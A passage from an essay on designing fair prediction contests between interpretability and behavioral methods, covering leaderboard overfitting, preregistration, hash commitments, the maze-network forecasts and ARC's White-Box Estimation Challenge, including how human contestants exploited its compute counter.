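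The organizers describe the task as judging whether the model stays correct on every changed version, but under their scoring rule a model that fails on four versions out of ten would count as robust. They plan to exclude cases that are not clear-cut, which should remove most cases like this.

Of the 180 problems, 150 are for training and 30 are for a private test. With at least eight models, this gives about 1,200 training cases and 240 test cases. Half the problems in each set have never appeared online. Entries run on the organizers' computers without internet access, with one hour per problem on eight GPUs. These measures protect well against leaks of the test problems.

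The problems are certain to be new to entrants, but the kinds of change may not be. The organizers have published a list of the kinds they had implemented, and they don't describe reserving any for the final test. Entrants may not use extra labeled data for the same kinds of change, but this only limits how much they can practice. A changed problem may therefore be new to the model even if entrants have practiced on that kind of change. The public data also covers every type of model in the private test.

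This allows an entry to score well without detecting anything about how a model reasons. If one model is fragile on most training problems, an entry can recognize that model and answer 0 every time. Random guessing, at 50%, is too weak a baseline. A better one would predict from the model's name and the kind of change alone, much as predictions from training settings alone beat those from attention heads on Li and colleagues' familiar networks. The organizers plan to report accuracy separately for each model and each kind of change, which should help expose such shortcuts. The risk may be greater in the version on Fields Model Initiative's *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* page, where each problem comes with either the highest-ranked robust model or the highest-ranked one that relies on a spurious pattern. If the same few models keep filling these roles, an entry can score well just by recognizing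 them.

The organizers tested two baselines on a sample of cases from one 8-billion-parameter model. A probe on the model's activations reached 58.4% (±7.5), and a classifier based on signs of confidence in the model's written reasoning reached 69.2% (±10.1). The margins are too wide to show that the confidence classifier is better. If its signals come from token probabilities, it also counts as a behavioral method. The probe used the best-performing layer. If the organizers chose that layer using the same scores they reported, part of the probe's eight-point lead over guessing is a selection effect.

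Both figures come from tenfold cross-validation, in which a classifier trained on the rest of the sample predicts each tenth. This tests the classifier on new cases of the same kind, and from the same model, as those it trained on. Keeping all cases from each problem in the same tenth would be a stricter test of how well it predicts cases from new problems.

#### A live leaderboard on the private test

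The leaderboard shows results on the private test set in real time. Štefánik and colleagues promise to limit submissions but give no number, and they describe no second set for the final ranking. If the 240 cases were independent, the best of 20 submissions that perform at chance would score about 56% on average. However, several models may fail the same hard problem, and an entry may give the same answer for all of them. In the extreme case, the test would be equivalent to 30 independent cases, and the best of 20 would average 67%, close to the stronger baseline.

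A simple fix would be to run the leaderboard on some of the 30 problems and rank the final entries on the rest, but both sets would be small. Taking the leaderboard's problems from the 150 training problems instead would keep all 30 for a single final test, but leave less training data.

#### Running the model on home-made variants

The published rules allow entrants to use weights, activations, token probabilities and "any other black-box statistics". They don't explicitly ban running the target model on altered versions of a test problem. An entry could have a language model rewrite the problem many times, then run the target model on each version and count how often its answer changes. The entry wouldn't need to solve the problem, because every test case starts from a correct answer, and rewording, renaming and typos don't change that answer.

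An entrant could write variants of the original problem and run the model on them, which would copy, on a small scale, the procedure that produces the correct labels. An hour on eight GPUs should allow many runs of a model with under 10 billion parameters, though fewer of the largest ones. The ban on extra labeled data might rule this out, but it seems aimed at training data. Štefánik and colleagues assume, as they acknowledge, that a model's behavior on the original problem will usually not be enough to judge its robustness. That assumption doesn't cover the model's behavior on variants that an entrant writes.

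If such an entry won, the result would be evidence about the value of testing but not about interpretability. The organizers could forbid running the target model on altered test problems, or rank separately any entries that do so. They would learn more by building the rewriting program themselves, giving it the same hour of computing, and publishing its score as a baseline. Contestants who used the model's internals and beat this baseline would have found something that an hour of direct testing missed.

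Štefánik and colleagues scheduled the final leaderboard for 1 December 2026, ahead of a workshop later that month. No results appear to be public as of 5 December.

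## Committing to forecasts before the outcome is known

A held-out shift keeps contestants from tuning their methods on the test, but they can still decide afterward what their findings implied. *Hindsight interpretation* is treating an internal finding as a prediction of a behavior only after the behavior is known. Experts in other fields make a similar mistake unintentionally. *Forecasting Tournaments* (2014) describes how the psychologist Philip Tetlock collected about 29,000 predictions from 284 experts on subjects such as wars and economic growth. Tetlock found that the experts were prone to hindsight bias, the tendency to believe one had expected what happened, and struggled to beat even simple statistical models.

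### How a finding comes to fit the outcome

A researcher studying a network collects many findings about it, such as what a probe detects or which features are active. After seeing what the network does on a new input, the researcher picks a finding that fits and presents it as the explanation. Every statement in the resulting paper may be true, but the paper still misleads readers because it omits the findings the researcher would have picked if the network had done the opposite.

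A rough calculation shows how easily a match turns up. One layer of the maze-solving network described below has 32,768 activations. Suppose each is high or low at random on every test case, and the researcher compares them with the outcomes of ten yes-or-no cases. The expected number that match all ten is

32,768 ÷ 2¹⁰ = 32.

Someone who had to name a single activation in advance would have had a 1 in 1,024 chance. Many real activations are correlated, which leaves fewer distinct candidates. But researchers also add candidates by looking at other layers, combining activations and choosing thresholds.

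The maze network also shows how one finding can support opposite forecasts. Langosco and colleagues, who trained the CoinRun agents, trained this network to guide a mouse to cheese. In every training maze, the cheese was in the five-by-five block of squares at the top right. When the cheese is elsewhere, the mouse often reaches a fork where one path leads to the cheese and the other to the top-right corner. *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network* (Turner, Mini and colleagues, 2023) reports that one group of activations halfway through the network, channel 55, is positive at the position of the cheese and negative elsewhere.

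Suppose a forecaster knows only that the network tracks the cheese, and must predict which path the mouse will take. Perhaps the network tracks the cheese because the mouse is heading there, so the mouse will take the path to the cheese. But in training the cheese was always in the top right of the maze, so a network heading for that corner could also have used a cheese detector, and the mouse might ignore cheese placed elsewhere. The mouse reached the cheese in 69.1% of the mazes where the paths to the cheese and the corner split, so whichever path it takes in a single run, one of the two explanations will seem to have predicted it.

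A commenter on the post raised a similar problem, asking why the team described channel 55 as part of the agent's motivation and not as its belief about where the cheese is. The reply was that changing the agent's belief about the cheese's location counts as changing its cheese-seeking motivation. That is a reasonable use of "motivation", but it doesn't help predict which way the agent will turn. A usable forecast would give a probability that the agent reaches the cheese in a particular maze.

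### Patterns that did not hold on other data

*An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) documents a case of this kind in BERT, an early language model. The Google researchers looked for the sentences that most strongly activated neuron 221 in the last layer. Among questions from Quora, the top sentences were about the meaning of songs. Among Wikipedia passages, they described events and began with dates. In novels, they were about people taking things out of pockets and briefcases. Someone who had looked only at the Quora questions would have had a convincing but wrong account of the neuron.

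The researchers checked how common this was, using four collections of text. Annotators looked at sets of ten sentences without knowing whether they were top sentences or random ones. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the sets for individual neurons, compared with 14% of the sets of random sentences. But they also found one in 82% of the sets for random directions, which are arbitrary mixtures of all the neurons. So a clear pattern was not evidence that a neuron had a special role. On average, each neuron showed 2.5 different patterns across the four collections.

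Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the illusion partly to the datasets, each of which covers only a small part of English, and partly to BERT, which represents similar sentences in similar ways. As a result, the sentences that score highest along almost any direction will resemble each other. The researchers recommend testing every interpretation on several datasets. In a prediction contest, a contestant would write down "neuron 221 responds to questions about songs" before looking at the Wikipedia passages.

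Many interpretability methods now alter activations as well as read them, but researchers still argue about when the results are illusions. Makelov and colleagues, in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023), warned that patching a chosen direction can change a model's output by switching on a pathway that the model doesn't normally use, so the direction wrongly appears to carry the information. Wu, Geiger and colleagues, in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024), answered that this definition of an illusion can also cover intuitive and desirable explanations, and that the illusions seen in practice came from how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated the method. Forecasts on new inputs would show whether an explanation helps anyone predict the model's behavior, but they would not settle which side is right about the mechanism.

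In a more recent account, one of the researchers who built *Pando*, the benchmark of models with hidden decision rules, describes repeatedly adjusting prompts and the surrounding code until an interpretability tool seemed to work on the examples at hand. Each time, either the researcher had noticed only the favorable part of the output or the improvement was not statistically significant. The researcher believes that most of the tools showed what a model represents and gave similar output whatever rule the model had learned. Such output will nearly always contain something relevant, so it is easy to find support for the right answer once you know it. Good intentions are unlikely to be enough protection, since this happened to someone who was building a test of these tools and had the correct answers available.

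### The maze forecasts of 2023

Before publishing their findings about the maze network, Alex Turner's team asked other people to predict them. Turner, posting as TurnTrout, published the questions in *Predictions for shard theory mechanistic interpretability results* (2023). Shard theory is the idea that a trained network has several goals, each of which becomes active in certain situations. The team members had already recorded their own predictions individually, and Turner promised to share the results whether or not they were impressive.

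Some questions were about behavior, such as which features of a maze would make the mouse more likely to go for the cheese. Others were about internals. One asked whether the network had a single goal that it planned toward, several goals that depended on the situation, or something weirder. Another asked whether the team could easily redirect the mouse to a range of places, in at least 75% of mazes, by editing no more than a given share of the activations. Five commenters gave these probabilities:

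| Forecaster | Single goal | Several goals | Something weirder | Redirection by editing at most 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 40% | 50% | 15% |
| B | 0.5% | no figure | 99% | 35% |
| C | 10% | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| D | 10% | 20% | 70% | 40% |
| E | 80% | 15% | 5% | 1% |

In the paper that followed, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) concluded that the network pursues several goals depending on the maze, so four of the five were right to doubt a single goal. Picking the best of those four is harder. The team's earlier post had stressed that the agent's goals were richer than a combination of "get the cheese" and "go to the corner", which could justify favoring those who expected something weirder. The team itself also judged the outcome, and its own theory had led it to expect several goals.

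The editing question has no clear answer either. Setting a single activation in channel 55 to a high value, which changes about 0.003% of that layer, often drew the mouse to the corresponding place in the maze. This worked well toward the upper right and less reliably elsewhere. People could disagree about whether that counts as "easily" reaching "a range" of places. If it does, the answer is yes, which all five forecasters had thought unlikely and E had nearly ruled out.

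Forecaster D also answered the detailed questions about behavior. D gave a 90% chance that the mouse would go for the cheese more often when the cheese was closer to the corner in a straight line. Turner's team found that this distance was the strongest influence. D gave only a 35% chance that a fork closer to the corner would have the same effect. The team had expected that effect, but its first analysis suggested the opposite.

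The forecasters noticed problems with the wording. Two items began "We will conclude that", and B answered both with "conclude what you want%". A did not know what the team meant by calling one method "more promising" than another. A less obvious problem was that the forecasters read the same scale in different ways. One question asked how likely it was that two parts of the network would agree at least 25% of the time, at least 50%, and so on. B gave 98% and 95% for the first two. A gave 30% and 45%, but the second number can't be higher than the first, because parts that agree at least 50% of the time also agree at least 25% of the time. A's five answers add up to 100%, so A evidently read the thresholds as separate ranges. Scoring A's answers as written would have penalized A for misreading the question and shown little about how well A understood the network.

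Turner promised a retrospective with the answers, but no scored version appears to be public. The exercise is still useful because anyone can compare what people expected with what the team found. However, there is no written prediction for one of the team's most striking results. Turner guessed that moving the positive values in channel 55 would move the mouse, and tried it immediately.

### What a preregistration has to fix

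*Preregistration* means recording predictions and the analysis plan, with a date, before outcomes are known. A prediction contest requires at least eight decisions in advance. The table gives an example of each for a contest on the maze network.

| What to fix | Example |
|---|---|
| Target model | The network file that Langosco and colleagues trained with cheese at the top right |
| Inputs | 1,000 mazes from a list that the organizers hold until the methods are final |
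| Outcome measure | Whether the mouse reaches the cheese within 200 moves, in one run per maze |
| Probabilities | One number from each arm for each maze |
| Method version | All code, settings and prompts, and the exact version of any language model used |
| Exclusions | Mazes without a fork between the cheese and the corner |
| Analysis | The score, the baseline, and how to calculate the margin of error |
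| Decision rule | How large a lead counts as showing that the tool helps, and what the organizers will conclude otherwise |

The importance of several of these becomes clear only when someone runs the experiment. The exclusion in this example would remove a lot of data. In one analysis of 10,000 runs, the team kept only the 5,239 from mazes with a fork. In some mazes the mouse goes to neither the cheese nor the corner. If the contest question were "cheese or corner?", the organizers would have to decide how to count those runs after seeing the results.

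The outcome measure deserves the most care because researchers often have good reasons to change it. To test whether channel 55 and ten similar channels affect the mouse only by tracking the cheese, Turner's team overwrote their activations with values from other mazes. In the first post, this changed the probabilities of the mouse's moves by an average of 1.26% if the cheese was in a different place in the other maze and by 0.88% if it was in the same place. Turner found the difference a bit weaker than the hypothesis implied. In the later paper, the team instead counted how often the most likely move at the fork changed, which was 40% and 11% of the time, respectively. The second measure may well be better, since the team had already pointed out that the average could hide large changes at a few important squares. But readers can't tell how many other measures would have looked less impressive,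 and fixing the measure in advance would have removed that doubt.

One commenter on Turner's questions suggested also recording conditional predictions, such as "if my assumption holds, I expect this, and if not, I expect that". Someone who records only the final forecast can explain a failure by giving up whichever assumption they care about least. In the maze example, a forecaster could write that if channel 55 drives the mouse toward the cheese, blocking it will make the mouse take the path to the corner more often, and if it doesn't, blocking it will change little. The result then counts against a specific assumption.

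If an arm has to make hundreds of forecasts, its members can register the program that makes them and let the organizers run it. They need to freeze every part of the program. A company may update a hosted language model under the same name, so members who rely on one should submit all their forecasts before the deadline or use a version the company promises to keep unchanged.

### Keeping a forecast secret until it is opened

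A public post is the simplest way to date a forecast, but other contestants can copy it. It could also affect the outcome if the target model's developers read it and retrain the model. A cryptographic hash lets forecasters prove what they predicted without revealing it early. A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string, its digest, and even a tiny change to the file produces a completely different digest. In practice, nobody can work backward from the digest to a well-protected file or find a second file with the same digest. The procedure has four steps:

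1. The forecaster writes the forecasts in a file and adds a long random string.
2. The forecaster computes the file's digest and sends it to the organizers, who publish it with the date.
3. After the deadline, the organizers run the target model and publish the outcomes.
4. The forecaster releases the original file, and anyone can recompute the digest and check that it matches.

If the file held only a whole-number percentage, with no random string, a rival could discover the forecast by computing the digests of all 101 possible values and seeing which one matched. The date has to come from someone other than the forecaster, because people can set their own computer's clock to any date. Organizers can use the same procedure for the test inputs by publishing a digest of the list at the start, which proves that they did not swap in different mazes after seeing the forecasts.

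A hash can't prevent every kind of cheating. Someone could register hashes of 1,024 files, one for every possible combination of ten yes-or-no answers, and open only the file that proved correct. Organizers should accept one hash per arm and count an unopened file as a failed forecast. A forecaster could also know the outcome before registering a hash. If the target model is public, anyone may have run it already, so the inputs have to stay secret until the forecasting method is final.

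Even an honest, dated forecast can later be described as broader than it was. In the 2023 post, Turner gave a 60% chance that simple edits to activations could quickly remove or change a language model's values, without retraining. According to Turner's notes, this estimate fell to 35% on 4 March and rose to 65% on 9 March. After Anthropic released a version of Claude steered to fixate on the Golden Gate Bridge, Turner claimed credit for having given a 60% chance that the technique would be "a big deal" for language models. Turner deserves credit for an early and unusual forecast, but the statement in the post was narrower. Readers can see the difference only because the original wording and later revisions are still available.

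### When rival camps agree on the test

Opponents can also agree in advance on what each result would mean. Consciousness researchers tried this with two leading theories. According to *global neuronal workspace theory*, people become conscious of something when the brain broadcasts information about it widely, and the front of the brain plays an important role. According to *integrated information theory*, consciousness depends on how strongly the parts of a system affect one another, and it arises mainly toward the back of the brain. Each theory had its own supporting evidence, but nobody had compared them directly.

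*Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments that supporters of both theories designed with a neutral group, the Cogitate Consortium. Together they preregistered the predictions on which the theories differ, the expected outcomes, and how to interpret them. The researchers then recorded brain activity while 256 people looked at images.

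Both theories failed some of the tests. Integrated information theory predicted that areas at the back of the brain would stay synchronized as long as an image was in view, but the researchers did not find this. Workspace theory predicted a burst of activity at the front of the brain when the image disappeared, but this burst was largely absent. The consortium's press release, idw's *Rethinking Consciousness* (2025), concludes that the results challenge core assumptions of both theories.

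Despite the agreement, the argument continued. In their commentary on the results, supporters of integrated information theory count two of its three predictions as confirmed and maintain that the findings support its overall claim about the back of the brain. PsyPost's *Consciousness remains a mystery after major theory showdown* describes the debate as sometimes acrimonious, with a low point in 2023, after the first results came out. That year, more than 100 researchers signed an open letter calling the theory pseudoscience. One of their objections was that the experiments had tested predictions made by particular theorists, which did not follow from the theory's core ideas.

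If the interpretability arm loses a contest against behavioral methods, its supporters can object that the tool needed more training, that the forecaster used it badly, or that a different kind of tool would have won. Karvonen and colleagues' result leaves all three explanations open, and some may be correct. Each side should therefore write down before the contest which claim a loss would count against. An interpretability team might agree that a loss would count against this tool with this forecaster, but not against tools that trace circuits. It would then have a harder time claiming a narrow win as evidence for interpretability in general. The consciousness researchers did much of this and still disagreed afterward, but everyone can see which predictions failed.

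### Leaving room for exploration

Some researchers worry that preregistration stifles exploratory work, and the maze project shows why. The team could not have planned its discovery of channel 55, which came when one member, Peli Grietzer, looked through the channels affected by an earlier experiment and noticed that one was active where the cheese was. The team valued quick experiments over literature reviews and theory, and this approach produced most of its interesting results.

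Preregistration can still let researchers try whatever they like on one set of cases, as long as they then test what they find on cases they have not used. Turner's team did some of this. In a first analysis of 10,000 mazes, it found four distances that seemed to influence the mouse. One, the distance from the fork to the corner, had an effect in the unexpected direction, and a more careful analysis led the team to dismiss it as a statistical artifact. The team had highlighted another, the straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese, because shard theory had led it to expect that influence. On a fresh batch of 10,000 runs, leaving this distance out did not reduce the accuracy of the predictions, and the team downgraded its evidence for the influence to weak.

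A computer can easily generate as many new mazes as anyone wants, but new test cases for large language models may require expensive experiments. Researchers should therefore set some cases aside at the start, because if they explore on all of them, none will be left for a test. A team that later sees a good reason to depart from its plan can do so if it also reports the planned analysis and labels the new one as exploratory.

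## Matching compute, effort and access between the two sides

A contest that compares kinds of evidence should give the two arms different evidence and the same amount of everything else. Even if both arms commit to their forecasts honestly, the contest is unfair if one had ten times as much compute or years more practice with its tools. Organizers who equalize one resource often leave another unequal.

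### Which resources can differ

| Resource | How one side can end up with more | A way to equalize it |
|---|---|---|
| Computation | Counterfactual simulation reruns the model for every comparison story, while reading off the model's confidence takes one run | One budget that covers every run and every tool |
| Money | One side's tool cost a fortune to train before the contest began | A spending cap that includes the cost of building tools |
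| Researcher hours | One team has worked on its method for years | Have the same team enter both arms, and log the hours |
| Skill of the forecaster | One arm uses a stronger language model | The same forecaster in both arms, repeated with several forecasters |
| Tuning effort | One side tries 20 prompts and the other tries one | The same number of scored attempts |
| Training data | The arm with the weights also gets the training record | Give the record to both arms or to neither |
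| Experiments | One arm may test edited prompts and the other may not | The same number of runs for each |

The two sides must have unequal access to the weights, because that is the difference under test. But if the interpretability side gets the training data too and the behavioral side doesn't, the interpretability side might win because of the data. Brown and Young predicted what maze agents would do from the agents' training history, without looking at any activations.

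Up-front costs are difficult to treat fairly. If a tool costs *K* to build and *c* per forecast, and each experiment it replaces costs *b*, the tool is cheaper only after more than *K*/(*b* − *c*) forecasts. The investigations that Karvonen and colleagues used to train Qwen3-8B as a forecaster cost about $26,000, and a CHIVE experiment costs at most about 10 cents. Even if each forecast were free, the forecaster would have to replace at least about 260,000 experiments to recover that cost. Such a forecaster makes sense for experiments that are far more expensive, or too dangerous to run. Organizers who include building costs in the budget therefore need to say how many forecasts they are spreading them over.

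Using the same forecaster in both arms doesn't fully equalize skill, because a language model has read far more ordinary prose than lists of sparse-autoencoder labels. The effect of a tool can also depend on the forecaster: one tool made Gemini do much worse but barely affected two others. Organizers could train the forecaster on the same number of examples of each kind of evidence before the contest.

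Nobody can measure effort precisely, but organizers can choose which side gets any extra. A result is more convincing if the extra effort went to the losing side than if it went to the winning side. Karvonen and colleagues, for example, put extra work into the prompts for their interpretability tools, and the tools still added nothing.

### Running the model on the test case

Contestants who can run the target model on a test case can read off the answer, so organizers have to ban such runs or count them against a compute budget. A ban suits questions about a single outcome, such as whether the mouse reaches the cheese in one particular maze. If the question is how often a model fails across a million inputs, ten runs give only a small part of the answer. In that case the runs are legitimate evidence, and an interpretability method should have to estimate the failure rate better than ordinary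 runs using the same amount of compute.

A ban on running the model is hard to enforce against contestants who have the weights, because they can run it on any input they are given. Organizers can run the contestants' programs themselves, as TrojAI did, or give contestants recorded activations instead of the network. Recordings can also reveal too much, because the last layer's activations at the end of a prompt almost determine the first word of the answer.

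CHIVE barred all edits to activations. This closes a loophole, but it also removes the main way interpretability researchers test causes. Behavioral forecasters can run a test similar to activation patching from outside the model by editing a prompt and watching the response, so a rule that allows edits to prompts but not to activations favors the behavioral side. If a rule forbids both, the interpretability side has only correlations to work from.

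A fairer rule would restrict the inputs and leave the type of experiment open. Both sides could run any experiment on practice inputs, and each run would count the same toward their compute budget whether it changed the prompt or the activations. Neither side could run the model on a test input. In CoinRun, for example, contestants could disable part of the network in ordinary levels but not in levels with a moved coin. The organizers would have to define how closely a practice input may resemble a test input, since running the model on a test prompt with one unimportant word changed would usually reveal the answer. Counterfactual simulation would need an exception, because it copies activations from the run on the test input into other runs. The organizers could supply those activations and count only the other runs toward the budget.

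### One budget for every method

The clearest compute-matched contest so far is the White-Box Estimation Challenge, which the Alignment Research Center (ARC) opened in May 2026 with the machine-learning competition platform AIcrowd. White-box methods use a network's internals. ARC also allowed black-box methods because it ultimately wants the best-performing algorithm, but it strongly expected the best possible algorithms to avoid sampling entirely.

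Contestants write a program that receives the weights of a network and must estimate the average output of every neuron in its last layer. The network is a multilayer perceptron with random weights. Its input *X* is a list of *n* independent random numbers from the standard normal distribution, and each of its *L* layers multiplies by a matrix of weights and replaces negative values with zero:

*h*⁽⁰⁾ = *X*,  *h*⁽ˡ⁾ = max(0, *W*⁽ˡ⁾*h*⁽ˡ⁻¹⁾).

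The program estimates the mean of each entry of *h*⁽ᴸ⁾. These means have no exact formula, so AIcrowd ran each network on a billion random inputs and used the averages as the correct answers.

AIcrowd scores a program by its mean squared error on the last layer, multiplied by the share of the computing budget it used. Under the rules for the two prize phases, the multiplier can't fall below 0.1, so an inaccurate program can't improve its score further by using less than a tenth of the budget. If a program exceeds the budget on a network, the grader replaces its estimates for that network with zeros. The budget counts arithmetic operations rather than seconds, so faster hardware gives no advantage.

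The obvious baseline is to run the network on *N* random inputs and average the outputs. If an output has variance *σ*², the sum of *N* independent outputs has variance *Nσ*². Dividing the sum by *N* divides its variance by *N*², so the expected squared error of the average is

*Nσ*² / *N*² = *σ*² / *N*.

Halving the typical error therefore takes four times as many runs, and each extra decimal digit takes 100 times as many.

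One run needs about 2*Ln*² operations, a multiplication and an addition for each weight, so a budget *B* allows about *B*/(2*Ln*²) runs, or roughly 65,000 in both prize phases. One participant, qi_zhang5, measured a variance of about 0.0405 on Phase 1 networks, which implies a squared error of 6.2 × 10⁻⁷ for that many runs. *A Technique Census of Phase 1* (jamesrahenry, 2026), a participant's survey of the published entries, reports an observed value of 6.47 × 10⁻⁷.

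Plain sampling gets the same score anywhere between a tenth of the budget and all of it, because halving the number of runs doubles the squared error and halves the multiplier. To beat it, a program has to get more accuracy out of each operation.

### Deep, narrow networks favored sampling

Phase 1 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge used networks 256 neurons wide and 32 layers deep, with a budget of 2.72 × 10¹¹ operations per network. The best methods tended to be variations of sampling, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026).

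These methods chose their inputs carefully. The networks have no constant terms, so doubling an input doubles the output. Contestants can therefore account for an input's length exactly and sample only its direction. Several teams replaced random directions with a Kerdock design, a fixed set of about 66,000 directions that covers the sphere very evenly. skye_nygaard (2026) reports in *Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature for White-Box Activation Estimation* that using such a design gave a score 4.2 times better than plain sampling.

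The design is the same for every network, so a strictly behavioral method could use it too. But the entries built on it generally also read the weights, for example to skip neurons that are almost never active. Everyone had the weights, so the contest compared sampling with analysis, which is not quite the same as comparing behavioral methods with interpretability. In *Bitter-lesson-pilled sampling-free propagator yielding 1.5e-5 raw MSE*, keenanpepper took the stricter view that sampling with well-chosen inputs still means running the network many times, and built an estimator without any sampling.

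One team, Team Puffi, competed on both sides. *Phase 1 Write-Ups, Team Puffi* describes an analytic entry, based on ARC's published method, that scored about 1.65 × 10⁻⁶. The team's sampling entry scored 9.1 × 10⁻⁸, about 18 times better. This is the closest the contest came to holding the researchers' skill constant, although the team may well have spent more time on one entry than the other. The sampling entry was also partly analytic. According to jamesrahenry, the team used an analytic estimate for the ninth layer to correct the final averages, which reduced the squared error by 17.6% (95% interval 7.8% to 26.3%).

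Analytic methods might have lost because fewer people had worked on them. Another participant, trim_qewas, investigated this by replacing one quantity inside an estimator with its true value and measuring the new score. That score is the best that any method working through that quantity could achieve, however much effort goes into it. An estimator that tracks only means and covariances would have scored 5.5 × 10⁻⁸ if it got both exactly right at every layer. jamesrahenry takes this as proof that the approach loses at this shape, since it would have placed only about fifth. But it would also have beaten Team Puffi's sampling entry, so this limit alone doesn't explain why the actual analytic entries did so much worse. A similar test would help in contests on language models, where the losing side can always say that its tool needed more work.

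### Wide, shallow networks favored analysis

For Phase 2, the organizers made the networks 1,024 neurons wide and 16 layers deep, with a budget of 2⁴¹ (about 2.2 × 10¹²) operations. AIcrowd explained that this would make methods like ARC's more competitive. ARC's method, *cumulant propagation*, calculates how each layer changes the statistics of the signals passing through it, starting with their averages and covariances and adding measures of how far they depart from a normal distribution. ARC's theory already implied that the method's advantage over sampling would grow with width, and ARC's experiments had used only four hidden layers. The first edition of *A technique census of Phase 1* cites a participant's measurements of a version that tracks the third of these statistics. The gain from this version shrank from a factor of 46 at a depth of 4 to 1.3 at a depth of 32, where it was also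 unstable.

The change had a large effect. 504aldo's *Everything we tried* describes an analytic estimator that was about 200 times better than pure sampling on the Phase 2 networks, yet ranked only around tenth on the public leaderboard in September. Advocates of sampling and advocates of analysis could each cite one phase of the contest as evidence for their method.

The organizers had a stake in the outcome and changed the test in favor of the approach they hoped would win. They said so when they launched the phase, and the change was sensible for a contest meant to improve a particular kind of algorithm. A contest meant to decide between two kinds of method should fix the range of network shapes in advance and report results for each. After Phase 1, jamesrahenry compared the methods this way across a grid of widths and depths. The depth at which sampling overtook analysis rose from about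 24 layers at a width of 64 to more than 48 at a width of 1,024. The network shape used in Phase 1 was almost exactly at this crossover.

The two approaches also work together. *Complementary Errors Beat Either Branch* (2026) describes a Phase 2 entry that gives an analytic estimate a weight of 0.75 and a sampling estimate a weight of 0.25. Let *A* and *S* be their expected squared errors and *w* the weight on the analytic one. Sampling errors average out to zero, so the two errors don't reinforce each other on average, and the blend's expected squared error is

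*w*²*A* + (1 − *w*)²*S*.

The best weight on analysis is *w* = *S*/(*A* + *S*), where *A* and *S* are the squared errors of analysis and sampling. The blend then has a squared error of *AS*/(*A* + *S*), which is always smaller than both *A* and *S*. If sampling has three times the squared error of analysis, the best weight is 0.75 and the blend has 25% less squared error than analysis alone. The entry's reported score is 24.85% better than its baseline. A method with three times the squared error of its competitor can therefore still improve the prediction usefully, provided there is enough compute to run both.

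Phase 2 submissions closed on 17 October. A participant asking a question on the contest forum gave 15 November as the date for announcing winners, but no final results for either phase appear to be public as of 5 December 2026. The scores above come from the public leaderboards and participants' own tests.

### Computation that the meter missed

The contest depended on an honest count of operations. AIcrowd wrote a counter called flopscope, which replaces the usual numerical library and adds up the operations in each call. In Phase 1, contestants could also compute outside the counter and pay by the second. The total charge was

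*C* = *F* + *λR*,

where *F* is the number of counted operations, *R* the time spent on everything else in seconds, and *λ* a price of 10¹¹ operations per second. ARC had warned at the start that contestants could hack the counter, for example by changing the totals held in memory. Most of the trouble came from its prices. AIcrowd's *Phase 1 update* (2026) lists several gaps:

- The counter charged the same for 64-bit arithmetic as for 32-bit, so contestants packed two numbers into one and got two results for the price of one.
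- Moving data was free, so they precomputed large tables and looked up the results.
- The price *λ* corresponded to roughly one processor core, but each program had 16 virtual processors. Some contestants used them to run fast sampling code that the counter never saw.

AIcrowd doubled the weight of 64-bit operations in the compute total, began including data movement, limited contestants' own code to one core, and regraded the affected submissions. It checked a random subset and found that the vast majority did not use the extra cores. One participant replied that the third gap was only partly closed, because a single core running well-optimized code does 1.5 to 2 times as much arithmetic per second as *λ* implies. The participant also pointed to entries in which counted operations made up about one part in 100,000 of the compute total. For Phase 2, AIcrowd banned all computation outside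 the counter and allowed 0.4 seconds per network for the program's own bookkeeping.

These gaps probably helped sampling methods more than analytic ones. AIcrowd was mainly concerned that teams used them to draw more samples than the rules were meant to allow, and more samples make a sampling method more accurate. Analytic methods often can't benefit from extra compute, because their error comes from their approximations. The public Phase 1 leaderboard may therefore overstate sampling's lead, though nobody has published an estimate of by how much.

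Some tricks are impossible to classify in advance. A contestant can pack 32 yes-or-no values into one integer and process them in a single operation. The counter can't distinguish this from ordinary integer arithmetic, so AIcrowd permits it, but ARC may disqualify an entry that uses it mainly to get around the budget. The organizers also allowed Strassen's method, which multiplies matrices with fewer multiplications than usual. 504aldo used Strassen's method and related engineering to cut the estimator's compute from 36.7% of the budget to 25.3%. This improved the score by nearly a third without changing the estimator's accuracy or revealing anything new about neural networks.

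Published limits also matter. One participant had rejected several approaches because the contest's code appeared to stop any program that took longer than 30 seconds on a network, but then found a graded entry that had taken 64.8 seconds. In the warm-up round, a preliminary check used an outdated budget and rejected valid programs. After a contestant noticed, AIcrowd corrected the check and regraded the programs, according to its *Feedback & Suggestions*.

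The contest measured compute only during the final run. According to AIcrowd's *Townhall Summary & Recording* (2026), contestants could train an estimator in advance on any amount of data, because the organizers had no way to track computation done elsewhere. jamesrahenry reports that keenanpepper published a set of 500,000 networks with their average activations, which several contestants used. Contests on language models will face the same problem on a larger scale, since sparse autoencoders and activation oracles need extensive training before use. Organizers can at least require each side to declare how much compute went into building its tools.

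### Fifty public networks

In Phase 1, the grader ran every submission on 50 public networks and 50 private ones, and the public leaderboard showed the score on the public networks. Teams could submit up to 50 times a day for about eight weeks, or roughly 2,700 times in total, which gave them many chances to tune their programs to the public networks.

In *Phase 1 final evaluation question*, marius_binner pointed to an entry that used exactly the same number of operations on every private network but a varying number on the public ones. The organizers confirmed that some submissions were overfitting to the public networks, even to their names. The rules allowed this, but it was unlikely to help teams win prizes, which depended only on a final test on newly generated networks. Each team could choose two submissions for that test. AIcrowd's *Phase 1 submission selection & Phase 2 Launch date*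 (2026) advised teams to pick the ones they expected to generalize, not the ones with the best public scores. For Phase 2, AIcrowd cut the daily limit from 50 submissions to 10.

Tuning can also fail without any intention to cheat. jamesrahenry describes how one contestant, kaileh57, looked for the best threshold below which to drop weakly active neurons. Slightly higher thresholds improved the score on the development networks but worsened it on 24 new ones, so kaileh57 kept the lower threshold.

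The public networks were also unusually easy. *A technique census of Phase 1* reports keenanpepper's calculation that a random choice of 50 networks from the full public collection would have been as easy only 0.19% of the time. An easy set makes every method look better, and it can also change the ranking if some methods handle hard networks better than others. Organizers can avoid this by measuring the difficulty of their public cases before releasing them.

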